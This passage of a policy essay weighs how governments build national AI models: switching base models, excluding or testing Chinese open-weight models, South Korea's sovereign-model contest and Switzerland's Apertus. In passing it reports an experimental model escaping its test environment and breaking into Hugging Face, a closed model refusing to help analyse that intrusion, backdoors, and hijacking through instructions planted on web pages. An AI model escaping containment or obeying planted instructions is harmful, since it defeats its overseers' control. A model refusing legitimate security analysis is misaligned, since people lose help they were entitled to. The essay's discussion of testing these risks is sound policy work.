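| The supplier changes or retires the model | Users have to accept it | The old version stays available |
| Someone finds a dangerous flaw | The supplier can fix it for everyone | The operator has to fix it |
| Demand doubles | The supplier finds the chips | The operator finds the chips |

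The first two rows favour the local copy, and the last two favour the hosted service. The Centre for Future Generations stresses that published weights come without deployment systems, safety tools or engineers, and that Europe has fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates for each vacancy in advanced AI engineering. A government that can't staff a local copy can't use the independence it offers.

I think most readers would grant that the holders' reply is still good for services that have to keep working at their present quality.

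If a clinic assistant built on a foreign open-weight model gives sound advice today, it will give the same advice next year even if the model's developer disappears. The country will depend on a supplier again when it next upgrades the model, but it will have time to look for a different one.

Having a copy of an open model protects a country less when it needs the strongest model available. More than 170 technology executives protested in an open letter that the June restrictions took the best tools away from cybersecurity defenders, and a year-old copy of an open model would not have replaced those tools. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance from a workshop held five days after the order, expects countries to negotiate assured access to foreign models and also keep a domestic or modified open model in case that access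 fails. The memo adds that many governments have yet to work out which of their uses need frontier models and which need only "good enough" AI. Until a government has done that, it can't know how much protection its copy gives.

### What changing the base requires

The second half of the reply is that a developer can move to another base model. The computing is the cheap part of the move. Repeating Singapore's further training on a different 32-billion-parameter model would again take about 2 × 10²² operations, or 17 days on 32 chips. Even if the first nine attempts failed, renting the chips for all ten would cost about $270,000 on the earlier assumptions.

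Changing the base model can also change the tokenizer, which adds work. The Qwen version of SEA-LION, for example, came with a different type of tokenizer from its predecessor's. After such a change, the developer can keep its training text but has to tokenize all of it again. If it had added local vocabulary to the old base, it has to repeat that too. If it adds 50,000 tokens to a model that represents each token with 5,000 numbers for input and another 5,000 for output, it creates 500 million new parameters that the foreign supplier never trained. A new base usually also requires a new teacher model for distillation, because AI Singapore's method is simple only if teacher and student use the same vocabulary.

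Evaluation probably takes longest, because people have to do much of it. The new model has different refusals, errors and weak spots, and the old test results are not a reliable guide to them. Clinicians grading 2,000 answers in each of five languages, at three minutes an answer, would need 500 hours. The developer must also retest the safeguards after its own training. Then every ministry or company that has fine-tuned the national model has to repeat its work on the new one.

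An experienced team would therefore probably need weeks of computing and several months of work in all to switch base models. AI Singapore has released versions built on four makers' base models since late 2025, which shows that a team with its data and tests ready can switch repeatedly, although the release dates don't show how long each version took. A customer of a hosted service can switch faster, sometimes by changing an address in its software and rewriting some instructions, but it still has to evaluate the replacement and can only choose among suppliers willing and allowed to serve it.

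How much money and work it takes to switch base models depends largely on what the developer already has. Local text, example dialogues, test questions and trained staff carry over to a new base, but the adapted weights do not. A developer can also do part of the work early by keeping a second derived model on another maker's base, tested and ready to run. The extra computing would cost a trivial amount compared with a national budget, but the clinicians would have to grade another 10,000 answers.

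## The case for excluding rival states' models, and the case for testing them instead

A second base model, tested and ready, protects a country if its supplier stops publishing models, but helps much less if a supplier has trained something harmful into the weights and nobody has noticed. The chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party think this danger is serious enough to keep Chinese models out of sensitive work. Their committees' joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, released in November 2026, deals with American companies, but most of its reasoning would apply equally to a national AI system built on Qwen or DeepSeek.

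### Law, policy and hidden behaviour

The chairmen write that a company that adopts a model also takes in the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it, and that more and more of those people answer to Beijing. Remler (2026) sets out the legal side in *Red Lines*, written for CNAS. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 compels all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts". Regulations from 2022 and 2023 require AI systems to "reflect socialist core values" and give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. Remler concludes that no Chinese company can refuse a request from the party.

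The committees add that Beijing wants the rest of the world to adopt these models. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy wrote of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". State funds and subsidised computing help the developers survive heavy losses. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* lists further motives: hedging against American limits on chip exports, enlarging the market for Chinese AI chips, and spreading Chinese technical standards to poorer countries.

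These motives explain why such good models are free. They are weaker evidence of sabotage, and in one respect they count against it, since a backdoor found in Qwen would ruin the market that the Chinese state has paid to build. China might accept that loss during a war over Taiwan.

The committees also argue that ordinary tests may miss important problems. They cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned a politically sensitive subject. A tester who never raised such a subject would have missed the problem. If testing can't show that a model is safe, information about its maker is some of the best evidence officials have left.

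The committees' remedy is narrower than this diagnosis might suggest. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that they would keep Chinese models out of federal agencies' systems and contractors' government work, subject to limited waivers, and out of the riskiest functions of critical infrastructure. Their 12 recommendations also include a provenance standard and an AI bill of materials, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). Remler describes the danger just as starkly but recommends no ban. *Red Lines* calls for public risk assessments within 72 hours of a Chinese model's release, classified adversarial testing, best practices for cloud companies to test the models they deploy, and monthly meetings with allies.

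### What the intelligence law requires

The duty to cooperate comes from Article 7 of the law, which also requires organisations and citizens to keep secret what they learn of intelligence work. Article 14 lets the agencies request necessary help. Neither article exempts AI developers, and a developer that received a request probably could not tell its foreign users. Article 7 requires the help to be in accordance with the law, but a company has little chance of contesting a request in a system that, as Remler puts it, tolerates no independent centres of power.

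The law creates a duty to help when an agency asks. It does not order anyone to put a backdoor in a model, and the duty is not evidence that an agency has asked for help.

How much a company could help an intelligence agency depends on what it still holds. DeepSeek can hand over what people type into its hosted service, the risk that worried the Czech agency NÚKIB. If a ministry runs a downloaded copy offline, DeepSeek receives no data from it to hand over. An intelligence agency that wanted to exploit that copy would have had to ask for the company's help before DeepSeek published the weights.

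China's content rules affect downloaded weights more directly. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* explains that any developer offering a model to the public in China must first show the Cyberspace Administration that the model passes the country's content controls. If the developer then publishes the same weights abroad, they retain the effects of training done to pass those controls. A ministry should therefore expect some political slant in a Chinese base model, whereas sabotage on an agency's orders is still an inference from the law.

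In June 2024 the US Commerce Department prohibited antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, regardless of how well it performed. Remler's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, in Just Security, explains that Russian law compelled the company to cooperate with the intelligence services and that its software had privileged access to users' systems. A clinic assistant on a closed server gives its maker no such access, but an agent that reads email, opens databases and browses the web comes closer. This precedent for exclusion therefore fits agents better than chatbots.

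### The Huawei comparison

The chairmen begin their report with telecoms. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from the Chinese makers Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and it worked. Congress later paid to remove it. Sharma (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Congress first set aside $1.9 billion, that approved costs then rose to $4.98 billion, and that the work is still unfinished after six years. Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, also points out that no state has been publicly confirmed to have used a Huawei backdoor for espionage. The precedent is therefore much stronger evidence that acting late is expensive than that the equipment was used for spying.

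| | Network equipment | Open-weight model on the country's own machines |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access | The supplier may service the equipment from a distance | The weights open no connection, though an agent or badly configured software can |
| Updates | The carrier needs the supplier's updates to fix flaws | The model stays the same until the operator replaces it |
| Removal | Crews replace radios and switches site by site | The operator deletes a file, then adapts and tests another base |
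| Copies | Each unit is an object that someone can find and count | Anyone can copy, alter and rename the model |

The downloaded model is much safer in terms of remote access and updates. According to Sharma, the remaining dependence is on the next release rather than on the file a country already has.

Removal is also easier, though not always quick. DoorDash, the American delivery company, told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately.

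The comparison understates the problem of copies, as the chairmen say. A developer can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin, and tracing those products is far harder than finding a radio on a mast. National models can make tracing harder still. A hospital using an application built on SEA-LION would need to find out which version the application contained to know whether the base model was American, Chinese or Swiss.

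Sharma thinks the comparison applies to everything sold around the weights, but not to the weights themselves. In 2006 ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit for a national network, without requiring the country to liberalise its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it had to split the follow-on contract between ZTE and Huawei. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign AI" system that would run DeepSeek on Huawei chips, but the government withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure.

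On this view, a ministry should worry less about downloading the model than about the cloud contract, chips and training courses that come with it. It can also buy these separately. For example, the United Arab Emirates built K2 Think on Qwen but ran it on American chips.

### Whether a ban could be carried out

In *Where the Weight Lies* (2026), Meyers, Jennifer Tridgell and Sharma ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. American experience so far suggests that whether a ban can be implemented depends on whom it binds.

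One proposal is to put Chinese laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which mainly restricts exports to the companies on it. SiliconANGLE, citing Axios, nevertheless describes listing as an effective ban on American companies' access without a licence. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, is already listed, and Remler notes that the coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have integrated its models anyway. By mid-October 2026 Washington had listed no Chinese laboratory over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

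Banning downloads would be harder still. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, calls a ban "unenforceable in practice" because dozens of other sites carry copies of DeepSeek and Qwen. JP Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or a derivative later hosted in Europe. Sharma doubts that a download ban would be lawful, and notes that every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing. Remler sees another option, a Commerce Department rule to stop American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese interfaces. That could work because the government can identify the hosts.

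A national AI system avoids most of these difficulties. A government that pays for a model can specify in the contract which base models are allowed, without policing what anyone else downloads. It still has to trust or check what the developer tells it, and it gives up some of the best base models. It also has to decide which models count as Chinese. Qwen certainly does, and a model that learned from Qwen's outputs might too.

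### Testing every model

Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser, believes the risks of Chinese models will exceed those of TikTok, but he prefers standards to a ban. Under his proposal, the Commerce Department would set minimum scores on standard safety tests, and American cloud companies could distribute only models that met them. Services would disclose where they process data, and customers in important industries could learn where the base model was trained. Federal contractors would face a stricter rule against any AI that processes data on servers within a foreign adversary's reach.

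The case for testing models instead starts from the fact that a model from any country can behave dangerously. In July 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban* recounts that Hugging Face first asked a closed American model to analyse the intrusion, but the model refused because it mistook the request for hacking. The company then turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. A ban on Chinese models would have prevented Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 to investigate, but would not have covered the OpenAI model that caused the break-in.

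Tests also show developers what to fix. If a test finds that a base model leaks records when it reads a web page containing instructions to do so, the national laboratory can retrain the model, restrict its tools or choose another base, and then measure the result. Knowing only that a model is Chinese would not help the laboratory find or fix the leak, and the laboratory might wrongly assume that an American model is safe. Remler argues that testing also helps diplomatically, because a ban without published evidence looks arbitrary to businesses and allied governments, whereas a failed test gives them a reason to act too.

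A voluntary standard can become mandatory. NIST's SP 800-171 began as guidance on protecting sensitive information and is now a condition in defence contracts. A health ministry could likewise make model tests a condition of its contracts, with stricter requirements for an agent that opens patients' records than for a tool that drafts leaflets.

Supporters of testing disagree about what to test. *Regulate, Don't Ban* proposes testing whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or escape human control. Those are reasonable conditions for market entry, but a model could pass all three tests and still mislead users about a border dispute or follow malicious instructions on a web page. Remler's list suits a national developer better: resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what it would otherwise refuse), agent hijacking, backdoors and political alignment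 with a foreign adversary.

Fedasiuk's jailbreak scores have another drawback when applied to derived models. A raw base model has had little training in refusing requests, so it would probably fail a jailbreak test no matter who made it. The test is useful when run on the finished assistant, after local post-training and with its filters and tools attached.

A neutral test could exclude mostly the same models as a ban. Remler writes that, on the evidence so far, no Chinese model would come close to passing, and Fedasiuk expects thresholds to exclude many of them. Over time, though, the two policies would exclude different models, because Chinese developers could fix their models to pass the test and carelessly built American models could fail it.

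Backdoors are where the testing case is weakest, and its own supporters contradict each other. Remler counts the presence of backdoors among the things that are "measurable". Fedasiuk says that no certification can guarantee their absence, even in a mid-sized model. The disagreement matters because the value of a clean result depends on how often the test would catch a backdoor that was there. If p is the chance of a backdoor before testing and d is the chance that the test finds one, then after a clean result, assuming no false alarms, the remaining chance is

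$$p' = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a ministry puts the chance of a backdoor at 2 percent for a rival's model and 0.2 percent for an ally's. If the rival's model passed a test that finds nine in ten backdoors, the chance would fall to about 0.2 percent, the same as for the ally's untested model. If the test found only one in ten, the chance would be 1.8 percent, and the risk would still depend mostly on the model's origin.

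A ministry can sensibly rely on tests for faults they detect well, such as poor resistance to hijacking, and consider a model's origin when judging the risk of faults that tests often miss. Origin is an imperfect guide even for those faults, because someone other than the developer can poison the training data or tamper with the model file.

Tests help only if somebody runs them. Microsoft's documentation states that models it does not sell directly, including open-weight Chinese ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and leaves customers to assess them. According to Remler, who worked on AI diplomacy at the State Department, American government testers examined DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. The joint American and British assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 took days. Remler thinks regular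 American testing would cost about $60 million a year, which is more than the cost of Singapore's whole programme for national models and talent. Smaller countries would have to share the work or use other governments' results.

Using more than one base model complements testing. Sharma calls a ministry that can retrain on an American model next quarter "a shopper", and regards Southeast Asia's mix of American and Chinese bases as a sophisticated hedge. Such a hedge protects against losing a supplier, but it doesn't remove faults from the model in use today.

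### Who stands to gain

Many opponents of restrictions earn money from open models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) warns against "premature restrictions on open models". More than 230 companies and organisations eventually signed this industry letter, dated 24 July. It concedes that modified versions are hard to trace once the weights are released. It does not mention China, although Washington was then debating what to do about Kimi K3.

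Nvidia, which signed, sells the chips that open models run on. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out the machines, Hugging Face distributes the weights, and DoorDash and Siemens use Chinese models themselves. Schnapper-Casteras is a partner at a venture capital firm with AI investments. In Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, another investor writes that a start-up with an 80 percent margin has 80 cents of each dollar for engineers and sales, while one that spends heavily on running models may have 45.

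Restrictions would also benefit some companies. Anthropic, which sells closed models, did not sign the letter. It opposes a blanket ban on open weights and favours safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, but it also wants measures against distillation by companies in authoritarian states. *Regulate, Don't Ban* calls these measures an indirect way of eliminating Anthropic's main open competitors. American developers of open models would benefit from the House committees' plan because it would exclude Chinese rivals and provide public support.

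All of this is a reason to give less weight to predictions about innovation and more to claims outsiders can check, such as whether a model resists hijacking. It doesn't show who is right.

### The same argument about American models

Other governments could use the exclusion argument against the United States. Remler reports that Chinese military commentators did so in 2023, arguing that Western AI systems learn Western political values from their data and could subtly influence users. The House committees make much the same argument about China's models.

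The other parts of the case also have American counterparts. In January 2026 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to give twenty million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organisations that were suing it (Ferrari, 2026, *The best AI you can own is Chinese*). The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from American providers even when the data is stored abroad. Washington also promotes adoption of American AI through an export programme that, as Fedasiuk describes it, offers partner countries complete AI packages, financing and technical volunteers.

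The Chinese and American governments may also limit the supply of models. In July 2026, FDD's *Beijing Grapples with Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) reported that China was considering export controls on its models, weeks after Washington had ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from Fable 5. American senators have since asked what standards and process their own government uses to decide when a model is risky enough to justify limits on export or on access by foreign nationals, in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) published by Senator Gillibrand's office.

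The order to OpenAI came from an open court, and Anthropic could say publicly that it disagreed with the June directive, whereas Article 7 would oblige a Chinese company to keep quiet. This difference should matter to a country that fears secret sabotage, but it matters less if the country's main fear is losing access, because Anthropic's objection did not keep Fable 5 running.

A government that applied the Kaspersky reasoning consistently would look first at hosted services from either country, then at agents with access to sensitive systems, and last at weights on a closed server. It might still treat Gemma and Qwen differently because it regards one government as an ally and the other as a threat. That is a political judgement about its own position, so Taiwan and Kazakhstan can reasonably reach different answers.

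### Open models from allies

Companies lose less by excluding Chinese models if a good alternative exists, and the committees want the American government to help create one. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says the inquiry examined whether American policy leaves companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

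Some candidates are already available. Nvidia's Nemotron is the base of Singapore's SEA-LION v4.8, and Ukraine chose Gemma after comparing it with OpenAI's gpt-oss. In July 2026 the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab published Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters and a permissive licence. Ferrari calls it the largest open-weight release from a Western laboratory, though it trails the leading Chinese open models.

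The two supply chains are also hard to separate. By its own account, Thinking Machines used a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to help train Inkling. A rule based on the maker would admit Inkling as American, while a strict rule based on ancestry would reject it. A country that kept Inkling and Kimi as its two bases would also have less of a hedge than it thought, because Inkling was trained partly using Kimi.

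Ferrari blames the terms of service of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which forbid other developers to train on their models' outputs. Western developers who obey these terms train on the outputs of Chinese models instead, some of which may themselves have been trained on the outputs of American models. The proposed remedy is a law that bars such terms, at least for American companies. The closed laboratories would lose some of their advantage under such a law, so they have reason to resist it.

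Sharma doubts that American laboratories will keep supplying open models without better incentives, since most of them treat these models as a side project. Nvidia is the exception because every open model helps it sell chips, but a country that takes up its offer becomes dependent on Nvidia instead. A government that wants to rely on neither the United States nor China can either use a model from a third country, such as one of Mistral's or the Swiss Apertus, or train its own.

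## The case for training a national model from scratch

A ministry can keep a downloaded copy of Qwen indefinitely, but the copy will become outdated, and Alibaba decides whether to release a better one. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026), written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a hypothetical organisation in 2028 that has to keep its data on its own machines and is stuck with a 2027 model because nobody has published anything newer. Kan, Wang and Patel add that licences are tightening. A business that makes more than $20 million a year by serving models must negotiate a separate agreement before it can offer Moonshot's Kimi K3. They propose pretraining a model of one's own and running it on one's own chips.

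Supporters of training from scratch also want to know what data went into the model. A laboratory that adapts Qwen3 can document the local text it adds, but not the data Alibaba used to train the model. Supporters also worry that engineers who only adapt existing models may be unable to build a replacement if foreign laboratories stop publishing theirs, because they get little practice in choosing data for a full pretraining run, designing a tokenizer or rescuing a failing run.

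A laboratory can keep training a downloaded model for as long as it likes, but it cannot remove anything from the original training data, or switch to a better architecture without starting again.

### South Korea's contest

In June 2025 the South Korean government acted on this argument by launching a competition, the Independent AI Foundation Model project. Kan and colleagues report that 15 consortia applied and that in August the government chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. It planned to drop the weakest about every six months until two remained. In the first round it rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips from SK Telecom and Naver for the other three teams, and spent about $45 million on data, mostly books, news articles and broadcasts from Korean companies. The contest's total budget was about $350 million. The target was at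 least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026).

According to the technology outlet Digital Today, guidance from Korea's science ministry defined an independent model as a domestic model whose developer does everything from design to pretraining, not a derivative made by fine-tuning a foreign one. Every version of Singapore's SEA-LION since 2024 would fail that test. The definition is harder to apply to a model with several parts, only one of them foreign, such as Naver's entry.

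### What Naver borrowed

Naver submitted HyperCLOVA X Seed 32B Think, which accepts pictures and sound as well as text. A language model can't read a picture directly, because it works on lists of numbers that stand for tokens. Suppose a nurse at a rural clinic photographs a rash. A vision encoder, which is a separate neural network, typically cuts the photograph into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers that reflects what it shows. A connecting layer converts these lists into the form that the language model uses for its tokens, and the model then reads the picture much as it would read extra words in the question. It still predicts one token at a time, with probability

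$$p_\theta\big(x_t \mid W E_\phi(\text{image}),\, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}\big)$$

where E is the encoder with its weights φ, W is the connecting layer and θ stands for the language model's own weights. A developer can train all of these. Naver took the vision encoder's weights from Alibaba's Qwen and froze them, meaning that its own training never changed them. It used existing weights for its audio encoder too.

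The ministry would have accepted a borrowed architecture. An architecture contains nothing learned from data, and two teams that train the same one from random weights on different data will end up with different models. Anyone who copies the trained weights, φ, gets what Alibaba's network learned from Alibaba's images without collecting the images or running the training.

Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said at the ministry's briefing on 15 January 2026 that teams had to do the training themselves instead of "free-riding on someone else's training experience" (transcript in Inven Global, *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project*, 2026). Using an outside encoder was common, but using its weights unchanged was not acceptable, and Naver was eliminated.

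The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* describes how the judges reached this result. Ten outside specialists studied the technical reports and training logs. They also considered whether a foreign licence could limit Korean control and whether teams had followed open-source rules. LG came first with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7. NC AI was eliminated because of its benchmark results, so two teams left the contest instead of the planned one. The ministry passed Upstage, although critics had compared its Solar Open model with China's GLM. It treated complaints about how Upstage and SK Telecom had credited outside work as a matter of ethics, not origin.

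### Naver's defence

Naver argued that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed ones were a minor part of the model, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026). Kan and colleagues add that Naver said it could replace the Qwen parts at any time. The ministry agreed that the encoders' licence was not a problem, but said that Naver had not asked about the encoders beforehand and that its explanation came too late to count.

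Accounts differ on whether the rule was clear. The ministry said that its guidelines gave examples and that it had held information sessions. Kan and colleagues write that the government settled the rule only after the teams had submitted their models. The ministry then promised more detailed guidance, with scores that would depend on how much of the training a team had done itself, which suggests that not everyone had understood the first version.

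Accounts also differ on what happened next. Kan and colleagues say the government refused to reinstate Naver, while The Korea Times reports that Naver accepted the decision and chose not to reapply. These accounts could both be true if Kan and colleagues are referring to the ministry's rejection of Naver's late explanation.

Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, told Digital Today that "what matters is the rights relationship". He sees no need to insist on training from scratch if the developer is free to modify and operate the model. Naver's model does well by that standard, because Alibaba can't take back an encoder stored on Naver's machines. Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University found the decision predictable, since the government wants these models for core national infrastructure and dependence on foreign technology would defeat that purpose.

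The decision is easier to defend as a test of skill than as a test of control. The government was paying for Korean teams to learn how to train models, and a team learns nothing about training encoders by copying one. Naver probably had about as much control over its model as the teams that passed had over theirs, though it could not say what images Alibaba had used to train the encoder.

The other teams also drew on foreign work. *"Reference Allowed"... Government Proposes a Compromise*, in The Asia Business Daily, cites one unnamed person in the industry who says that all five appear to have started from Chinese architectures, some without changing much. The article itself also says that none of the five had an entirely independent design. A senior official confirmed on 27 January that teams could use open models if they proved that they could design and pretrain a model themselves. One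 form of proof is a loss log, the record of a model's prediction error during training. A model with random weights gives roughly equal probability to every token in its vocabulary, so with 150,000 tokens its error starts near ln(150,000), about 11.9. The error starts far lower if the model is initialized with somebody else's trained weights.

### The best model goes out

The ministry gave the empty place to Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 people. Its Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one figure. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that this score was tenth in the world and the best outside the United States and China. Kan and colleagues estimate that the computing, including experiments, cost about $15 million, and conclude that every major state could afford to do the same.

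On 18 August 2026 the ministry eliminated Motif.

The scoring explains how this could happen. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert review for 35 and user tests for 25. Motif came first on benchmarks and last on the other two, according to Kan and colleagues, but only four points separated first from last on benchmarks, against 2.4 in the expert review and five in the user tests. The index supplied 25 of the 40 benchmark points, according to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026), a Korean report of the ministry's briefing. If the ministry converted index scores proportionally, Motif's ten-point lead over Upstage was worth only 2.5 points in the contest. Ryu said Motif's technology was outstanding but its model did less well on usability and practical application. Some people had suspected Motif of tuning its model to the tests. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis about this, and the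 firm found no evidence of systematic memorisation.

Motif is the strongest evidence that a small team can train a good model from scratch, but $15 million is a poor guide to what a government should expect to pay because it leaves out salaries and data. Motif also came out of Moreh, which already built AI infrastructure software, and it performed best in a contest that drew more than a dozen consortia. A country that funds a single project may get a weaker model.

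Removing Motif is also hard to reconcile with the aim of keeping skill in the country. Kan and colleagues warn that the company may have to move abroad to find money and chips. The ministry offered Motif no special support beyond the chance to apply to other programmes, and dismissed its objection in September.

### The target moves

By then the ministry doubted its own plan. In *독파모 끝까지 간다*, an interview for ZDNet Korea, Ryu told 이 (2026) that after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, companies and experts agreed that the contest was too small to keep up. The government will still finish the contest, choosing the final two from LG, SK Telecom and Upstage in February 2027. It is also planning a separate programme for frontier models, those near the limit of what AI can do.

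| | The contest | The frontier programme |
|---|---|---|
| Public money | about $350 million | about 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) |
| Chips per developer | about 1,000 | 10,000 or more |
| Private money | the companies' own | investment to match the state's |
| Aim | 95 percent of the leading models' performance | close to the best Chinese open models |

The chip figures come from the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, as reported by 서 (2026) in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐"*. The aim in the last row comes from Ryu, who says in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것"* (안, 2026) that competing on equal terms with American companies is unrealistic. So even with ten times the money, South Korea hopes only to roughly match models that anyone can download today. It would gain control of the next version and a workforce that can make one, but its model would be no better than an importer's.

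Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December, with 4.6 trillion won for the chips, data and people that a top-tier independent model needs (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부*). The government still has to say what it wants and by when, because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different", as Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University pointed out (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Finding users is another problem. Bae admitted that many Korean workplaces still run Chinese open-weight models (reported by 서 on 30 September), and Seong-yeop Lee expects companies and public bodies to drop the contest's models once a Korean frontier model exists. Byoung-chul Ko of Keimyung University wants the state to be the developers' first customer for Korean AI services.

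### Apertus and the documented model

In Switzerland, the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre built Apertus as a public research instrument and published nearly everything about it. It came out in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. EPFL's *Apertus* reports that the developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh, and that 40 percent of the tokens were not English. Thomas Schulthess, who directs the supercomputing centre, called the project "a means of strengthening AI expertise across research, society and industry".

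Training a model from scratch lets its developers control all of its training data, which they cannot do if they start from Qwen or Llama. The Decoder's *Swiss AI Initiative introduces Apertus as a fully open language model* reports that the Apertus developers used only public data and followed websites' instructions to keep crawlers out, even retroactively. If a newspaper had allowed crawlers for years but blocked them by January 2025, the developers also removed what earlier crawls had collected from it.

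They also made the model less likely to recite its sources. Ordinary pretraining adds up the prediction error over every token. The "Goldfish objective" leaves some tokens out:

$$-\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}), \qquad m_t \in \{0, 1\}$$

Where m is 0, the model gets no training in predicting that token, so it has trouble reproducing a long passage word for word.

The release includes the weights, the training code and recipes, the data, and checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, so an outsider with enough chips could repeat the training and check the developers' account. The licence permits commercial use, according to *Apertus: Swiss Open Source LLM* on the Open Source Initiative's forum. In *Apertus 1.5*, Anchisi and Rietz-Pankoke report that the later version 1.5 uses the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The team has also added 16 compact models for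 weaker hardware.

Sources disagree about the cost. CyberInsider's *Switzerland launches Apertus a public open source AI model built for privacy* puts the training at more than 10 million chip-hours. Tutorial of Life's *Apertus why fully open matters more* (2026), a personal blog, describes that figure as the first allocation to the whole Swiss AI Initiative, which also received 20 million francs. The formula C ≈ 6ND gives a rough check. For the larger model it comes to

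$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) \approx 6.3 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, slightly less than for Qwen3-32B. With the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier for Singapore, that is about 4.4 million chip-hours and $9 million, or six to seven weeks on the 4,096 Nvidia chips that the developers used at most. The blog's reading therefore looks more likely, though the smaller model, experiments and failed runs could account for much of the difference.

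Outsiders can inspect less of the Korean teams' work. The teams have to publish their models, but much of their shared data consists of books and broadcasts that the government paid for, and they probably can't redistribute those. The ministry's experts could inspect the training logs, which provides some accountability, but a hospital in another country has to trust what those experts report.

### What stays foreign

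Both countries train on Nvidia chips. Kan and colleagues say that South Korea can pay for land, power and buildings but can't buy a competitive chip industry, and that its own designers, Rebellions and FuriosaAI, remain behind. If chip supplies were cut off, the country could keep using the chips it already had, just as it could keep using open weights after a cut-off. With chips it owned, it could also train several more models before the chips wore out or became too slow. Kan and colleagues also note that Nvidia is the largest supporter of sovereign AI.

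The training data is rarely national either. Sixty percent of Apertus's text is in English, and a model trained from scratch on such a mix could still pick up foreign attitudes.

A model trained from scratch can still depend on a foreign one through synthetic text, which is training text that another model wrote. Inkling's developer drew on Kimi K2.5 in this way. A national team could likewise start from random weights, train on millions of answers from Qwen and show a flawless loss log, yet it would have relied on Alibaba's training at least as much as Naver did. Nobody at the January briefing asked about synthetic text.

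The ministry's idea of scoring teams by how much they train themselves suggests a scale, which could run like this:

| How far the developer goes | Cases |
|---|---|
| Light fine-tune of a foreign model | ChatBIT |
| Extensive post-training or distillation | The first K2 Think, SEA-LION v4.5 |
| Continued pretraining on local text, sometimes with new vocabulary | SEA-LION v4.8, TAIDE |
| Own language model with some foreign trained parts | HyperCLOVA X Seed 32B Think |
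| Own weights throughout, outside designs allowed | K-EXAONE, A.X, Solar Open, Apertus, K2 Think V2, SEA-LION v1 |
| Own weights and an original design | Motif 3, by its maker's account |
| The same, with domestic chips and no text from foreign models | None of these |

The order of the rows does not reflect how well the models are documented. Apertus shares a row with models whose data outsiders can't inspect, and a developer could qualify for the bottom row without disclosing anything.

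The cost also rises unevenly. Most of it comes between the third row and the fourth, because pretraining needs far more computing than regional training, as Singapore's figures showed. A ministry that only wants its assistant to keep working after a cut-off can stop at the third row. One that must account for every document in the training data needs at least the fifth row, and published data as well. Reaching the last row would require a chip industry, which few governments could create within the life of a model.

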